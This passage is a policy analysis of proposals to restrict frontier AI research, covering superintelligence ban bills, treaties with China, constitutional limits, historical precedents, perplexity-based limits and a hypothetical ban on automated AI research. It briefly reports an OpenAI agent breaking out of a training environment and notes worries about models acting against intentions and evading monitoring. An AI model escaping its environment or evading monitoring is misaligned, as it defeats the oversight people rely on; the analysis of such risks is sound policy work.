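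Another reply is that other governments may want limits for their own reasons. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban. A supporter of the British proposal, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, told fellow legislators that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". On this view, a government that built superintelligence would endanger itself, whatever its rivals did. ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, says it is working with legislators in other countries too.

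Trump is worried about China, though, and Britain's interest in a ban is little evidence that China would want one. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That is much less than a ban, which suggests that even sympathetic American politicians are far apart on what to ask for.

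Some heads of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Because nobody else has agreed to pause, these promises don't yet require the companies to do anything, but they make it harder for the companies to oppose a joint agreement later.

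### A treaty first?

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

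Sanders and Casar want the United States to adopt a ban at home while it negotiates agreements with other countries. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the aim of the agreements as preventing anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. Acting first would stop some dangerous research during negotiations that could take years, and it might persuade China that the United States was not just trying to hold China back. But American negotiators would have less to offer, because American companies would already have stopped. A joint ban would remove the most likely destination for displaced research, much as the flu researchers' international pause did in 2012.

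The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A much more efficient training method could do both, because it would let a group train a dangerous model on too few chips for inspectors to notice.

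The research ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on training runs. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but a small team testing a new method needs far fewer chips and can hide more easily. A treaty could also still restrict some safety research. An interpretability result that showed how to train models more cheaply could fall under the ban, whatever the researchers' aim.

### Approval, secrecy and free speech

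American courts could also limit what Congress does. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine two ways to restrict dangerous AI: requiring government approval before companies train or release a model, and classifying research results so that nobody can publish them. They favour both in principle (Scher works at MIRI), but they expect classification to be much harder to defend in court than an approval requirement.

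They base their approval process on the American systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for example, needs permission to build it and a licence to run it. An AI company would similarly have to show that a model was likely to be safe before training it, and might need further permission before publishing the weights or letting customers use it. The Act's charters, development plans and final approval resemble this system.

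The main constitutional problem is the rule against "prior restraint", which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption software, in which the courts distinguished code that people use to communicate ideas from code that only instructs a machine. The case supports their view only weakly, because it set no binding precedent and concerned software from academic research.

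Even if a model did count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged lacked those safeguards.

Mark and Scher see bigger obstacles in administrative law. Courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of major economic and political importance, so an existing agency probably couldn't set up such a system on its own. The Act would provide that authority, but the new department might still write rules more slowly than AI changes. They also advise Congress to specify when a company becomes legally entitled to develop a model, because the government must follow fair procedures before taking an entitlement away.

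The precursor ban could also be challenged as too vague. Courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids, and the ban relies on phrases such as "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate." If the law survived, researchers would have to guess what it prohibited and could go to prison if they guessed wrong. Universities overreacted to vague rules on stem cells when they risked only their federal funding.

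Classifying AI research is harder to justify legally because it directly stops people from publishing ideas. Courts would presume it unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Detailed instructions for building a catastrophic system might meet that test. A paper on a slightly cheaper training method probably would not, because any disaster would depend on what many other people did with it. Mark and Scher cite the Atomic Energy Act, which makes sensitive nuclear research secret, as a precedent.

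Around 1940, before the government required secrecy, the physicist Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld papers that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the opposite result from faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Germany lost time because its scientists could not read the withheld paper. The case is unusual because that paper would have corrected their mistake, and most of the underlying physics was already public.

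The Act's main prohibitions apply to AI systems, not scientific papers. An American researcher could apparently still publish a better training method, as long as nobody in the United States used it to build a banned system. This limit makes the law easier to defend, but developers abroad could use the method immediately. Classifying such research would make that harder, but would also hide some safety results from outside researchers who might find mistakes in them.

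## What the cases imply for the design of AI research restrictions

Governments and companies have restricted research in several ways, but researchers have measured few of the effects well. The table also includes the US-China tensions because they provide the best measurements of chilling effects, although they involved no ban on any research subject.

| Case | Form | Scarce input controlled? | Other money available? | Measured displacement | Measured chilling | Evidence |
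|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, 2001 | Funding condition | No | Yes, private and later state | No leakage share; no large lasting transfer visible | Anecdotes; 14% of scientists delayed plans after a 2010 court case | Fair for the early fall in output, weak for displacement |
| Select agents | Licence | Yes, pathogens | Not a way around the licence; federal funding rose about sixfold | None | Fewer papers per dollar, partly because funding rose | Fair for higher costs, weak for their cause |
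| Gain-of-function | Funding condition | No | Legal, but little sign of it | None | None | Weak |
| Encryption | Export control | No | Yes, companies' own | Named companies moved work; no share | Sworn statements | Weak for size |
| Chips | Export control | Yes, advanced chips | Yes, companies' own | Rented computing equal to about 1 million H100s | None | Fair for computing, weak for research |
| AI laws in force | Duties on developers | No | Yes, companies' own | No research; 11% of releases late or withheld in the EU | None | Weak guide to a ban |
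| AI companies' rules | Account terms and filters | Yes, closed models | Rarely helps | Anecdotes of switching models | Many refusals; lost projects uncounted | Fair for refusals, weak for lost work |
| US-China tensions | Investigations | No | Some | About 0.6, for doctoral students | Output 2–11% lower | Strongest |

None of the studies gives a leakage share for restricted research itself. The 0.6 in the last row is for students' choices of where to take a doctorate. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which form of restriction works best, so the argument for any design feature depends on reasoning about how it should work and on one or two cases that had or lacked something like it.

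### How frontier AI differs

Conditions on public funding would do very little to restrict frontier AI research, because companies pay for most of it themselves. A government would need licensing, a ban or controls on chips instead.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt argue that researchers move to countries with weaker rules after a breakthrough when three conditions hold: the technology has become more rewarding to develop, national rules differ, and people and companies can move. Frontier AI has become more rewarding to develop, and a ban in one country would make national rules differ. But moving is harder than it was in gene editing, because a frontier training run still needs thousands of scarce chips, whereas CRISPR had cut the cost of designing a gene-editing template from $1,000 to $65 by 2019.

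There are also few frontier developers, so an AI regulator could keep staff permanently inside each leading company, whereas the select agent programme inspects 230 institutions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. But if one large developer moved abroad, much of the field would go with it.

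AI results spread faster than laboratory skills do. Because Chinese developers are only three to six months behind American ones, a restriction has to take effect before a discovery is made.

Much safety research also takes place inside the companies that a ban would restrict, and it uses the same staff, models and chips as capability research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. A ban on automated AI research would stop the safety part of that plan too.

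### Definitions, scarce inputs and rulings

A narrow definition deters less permitted research because researchers can tell when a rule doesn't apply to them. Worked examples help too. If the 2014 gain-of-function pause had listed MERS mouse models as permitted, NIH might not have needed to exempt some of those projects later. But companies can more easily stay just outside a precise definition. Encryption exporters, for example, sold products without the encryption and let foreign partners add it. Precise definitions also go out of date, as California's computing threshold already seems to have done.

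Controlling a scarce input doesn't require judging what a researcher intends. It worked reasonably well for pathogens and has limited China's computing power, but it was never an option for encryption software. Chip controls will weaken as training methods become more efficient. They also burden safety researchers and encourage other countries to make their own chips. An exemption for small users, which the November 2026 chip rule already has, reduces the burden on safety researchers.

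Quick advance rulings would help with cases the examples don't cover. Michael Paul Johnson waited more than a year for permission to export an encryption program. The 2026 gain-of-function policy allows 90 days for a recommendation, which is between half and all of the American lead over China in frontier AI.

An AI regulator would therefore need to rule within days or weeks, and for that it would need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Without enough of them, it might refuse anything uncertain, as some university committees did under the unclear 2017 rule on killing pathogens. There appears to be no study of whether faster rulings discourage less research, but the cases of Johnson and the stem cell laboratories suggest that they likely do.

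### Protecting safety research

During the 2014 pause, NIH exempted 10 of the 21 affected projects, so a government can protect useful work inside a restricted field. This is harder in AI because the same experiment often serves both safety and capability research.

Anthropic has adopted a rule that restricts research according to its purpose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Safety research can continue during those 14 days, but Anthropic itself judges what each project is aimed at. Embedded evaluators could check those judgments against records of what the AI agents did.

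A law could also restrict how companies use the results of exempt research. If a company had to wait some months before sharing those results with the team training its next model, it would gain less by labeling capability research as safety work. But it would also take longer to fix the problems its safety researchers found, so the rule would need an exception for urgent fixes.

Researchers need funding as well as permission. Research on dangerous pathogens grew under the stricter licence because funding grew too. For AI, the funding would have to pay for computing and access to strong models as well as salaries, and an independent body should distribute it so that companies don't choose their own testers. The pathogen funding also brought many newcomers into contact with dangerous organisms. Giving more outside researchers access to powerful models would similarly create more ways for the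 models to leak.

### Following a company abroad

A company has less reason to move abroad if the restriction still applies to it there. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite cases in which US-based scientists took genetic research on embryos to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine "so as to not violate US federal law". A law that applied to American researchers and their money wherever they worked would have removed that reason to go abroad.

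Regulators can trace money most easily, because a company has to account for what it pays subsidiaries and partners. A restriction on funding could therefore have covered the American encryption companies that paid for development abroad. Regulators can also trace computing power fairly easily, as long as the chips need American export licences.

Restrictions on people are harder to design. After the Second World War, the United States imposed visa restrictions and travel controls on scientists who knew how to build nuclear weapons. Similar controls on AI researchers would affect many people born abroad, and the fall in output among ethnically Chinese scientists suggests that suspicion alone can seriously harm research. It would be safer to restrict what a company can transfer and leave its employees free to change jobs. Some would take valuable methods with them, and a foreign competitor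 that uses no American money or chips could still hire them.

### How one country's weak rules affect others

A country with weak rules can gain researchers while other countries suffer some of the harm from its accidents. In a survey experiment, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt told American respondents about a hypothetical controversy over genetically altered babies and randomly varied the country where it happened. Support for gene-editing research fell whether the controversy was in the United States or abroad.

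The experiment measured opinions about an invented event, so it doesn't show that governments would cut research funding. Real events have done lasting damage within one country, though. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American gene therapy trial in 1999, the field went away "mostly, for at least a decade", according to the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna. An AI accident in a careless country might likewise lead other governments to pass hurried bans that stop safety research too. The risk formula leaves out that harm, since it counts only the danger of the displaced work itself.

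Scandals can also lead countries to adopt more similar rules. China and South Korea tightened theirs after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, though O'Brien-Udry and Pratt call the wider evidence of convergence mixed. South Korea had already tightened its rules after a 2005 scandal over a cloning researcher's fabricated results, and some Korean scientists later moved their laboratories to the United States, China and Qatar. A government that tightens its rules alone after a scandal may therefore push research abroad.

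### Common limits

Research has little reason to move between places with the same rule. In 1973 leading geneticists announced a voluntary moratorium on some experiments involving viruses and toxins, which lasted two years until NIH guidelines replaced it. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work in gene editing today, because far more laboratories can do the experiments. Frontier AI still has so few developers that they could negotiate directly. But an agreement also needs inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades.

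In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

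One argument for shared rules is that cautious companies fall behind without them. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a training environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. So companies will sometimes slow down on their own, but these delays were short and voluntary.

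#### The perplexity yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity to set the limits, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity. Researchers normally use "loss", which is the logarithm of perplexity.

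Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but raised three objections to relying on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model is rewarded for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

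Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. This model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could appear to be within the limit.

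Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would then move work to the more dangerous method instead of to another country.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a limit would put more effort into methods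 it didn't cover.

These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, though they don't rule out common limits. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful but weaker than other proposals. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures reflect the danger more directly, but companies would find it harder to agree on how to calculate them.

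#### China

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland favors pausing American AI research first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate. Under this plan, if negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

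Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the United States to slow down, keep its export controls and seek coordination with China on safety. The disagreement is largely about how much delay safety requires. The United States could act alone if a few months were enough, but it would need common limits with China if the delay had to last years.

### End dates and measurement

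An end date makes the government show that a restriction still works. The 2025 gain-of-function suspensions were meant to be temporary but were still in force more than a year later. A government also has to plan how to remove what a restriction leaves behind, because export limits led software developers to use weak encryption keys, which they kept long after the limits ended.

The disadvantage of an end date is that companies can prepare for it and then catch up quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's warning that laboratories could use a period of limited pretraining to find better ways to train models. An end date also makes it more tempting to keep a team together abroad until the ban lapses.

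A government has to start collecting data before a restriction takes effect. The stem cell studies disagree partly because so few papers date from before 2001. Comparing companies would also be unreliable because there are only a few frontier developers, so a government would need records of individual experiments, researchers and chips. Those records are valuable to competitors, which is why Pachocki hesitated before publishing even OpenAI's perplexity figures.

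### Where the features conflict

A narrow definition leaves loopholes, and the usual remedy is a clause that also bans anything with a similar effect. That clause brings back the uncertainty the narrow definition was meant to remove. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by ruling quickly on proposed projects, but a company could submit many slightly different projects to find the most dangerous one that the regulator will approve.

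An exemption for safety research weakens controls on scarce inputs such as chips. If safety researchers may use any number of chips, a company can keep a large cluster running and describe much of its work as safety research. Limiting the computing power allowed under the exemption would prevent this, but it could also stop the largest safety experiments, which may be the only ones that use models similar to the next generation.

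Amodei writes that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). States could then close loopholes that Congress had missed, but researchers might have to comply with several definitions of banned research. One solution would be to let states add testing and reporting duties but require them to use the federal definition.

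End dates also make negotiation harder, because a foreign government has less reason to accept a permanent limit in exchange for an American one that expires in two years.

### A hypothetical ban on automated AI research

Suppose Congress passed a narrow law against AI systems that improve AI, as Casar wants. The clauses and numbers below are invented for illustration.

The law bans companies from letting AI agents choose and run capability experiments that together use more than 10²⁴ operations a month. That would take about 1,150 H100s running continuously at a third of their maximum speed, so most university groups would never reach the limit. In the law's examples, agents may not test hundreds of training methods overnight and begin the next round from the best one, but an engineer may ask a coding assistant to fix a bug.

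An employee's approval of each round counts only if the employee explains the choice in writing. Some companies would hire people just to write these explanations, but the research would still slow to the speed people can read and write. Small experiments are a more serious gap, since agents might discover a much better training method without reaching the limit.

A waiting period would be simpler. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days and 90-day waits about a year and a half, assuming companies don't make up the time elsewhere.

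Companies keep records of which agents use their chips, and embedded evaluators inspect those records. Data centres report any customer that rents enough chips to exceed the limit. A company could still split its work between several data centres, so the reports have to go to one agency that can add up the company's total use.

**Rulings.** The regulator answers companies' questions within 14 days and publishes each answer without commercial details. If it misses the deadline, the company may run the experiment it asked about only if the experiment stays below the monthly limit. Late answers then don't hold up small projects, and companies can't get a dangerous project approved by overloading the regulator.

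**Safety research.** Agents doing safety research may exceed the limit if evaluators approve the plan first. For 90 days, the company can't use the results to train a more capable model, except to repair a dangerous fault. This exemption would probably cause the most disputes, because evaluators would have to judge experiments that advance both safety and capabilities. A 1% levy on computing costs pays for outside safety research. At its recent spending, Anthropic would contribute nearly $100 million a quarter.

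**Work abroad.** The ban expressly covers an American company's foreign subsidiaries, the projects it funds abroad and the chips it rents there. Foreign buyers of advanced American chips accept the same limit as a condition of the export licence. Employees can still join a foreign company. The clause would do little about Chinese laboratories that use Chinese chips.

The government must seek an agreement with China and other countries on the same limit. Congress can raise the American limit if good evidence shows that foreign developers are far above it. American companies would have a reason to exaggerate that evidence, so the agency that assesses it should not depend on them for information.

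The law lapses after two years unless Congress renews it. Companies hand over records from the two years before it began, and independent economists track where experiments take place, where researchers go and how much safety research continues. If many projects suddenly use just under 10²⁴ operations a month, companies are probably splitting their work to avoid the limit. Congress could decide in advance how large a leakage share would count against renewal.
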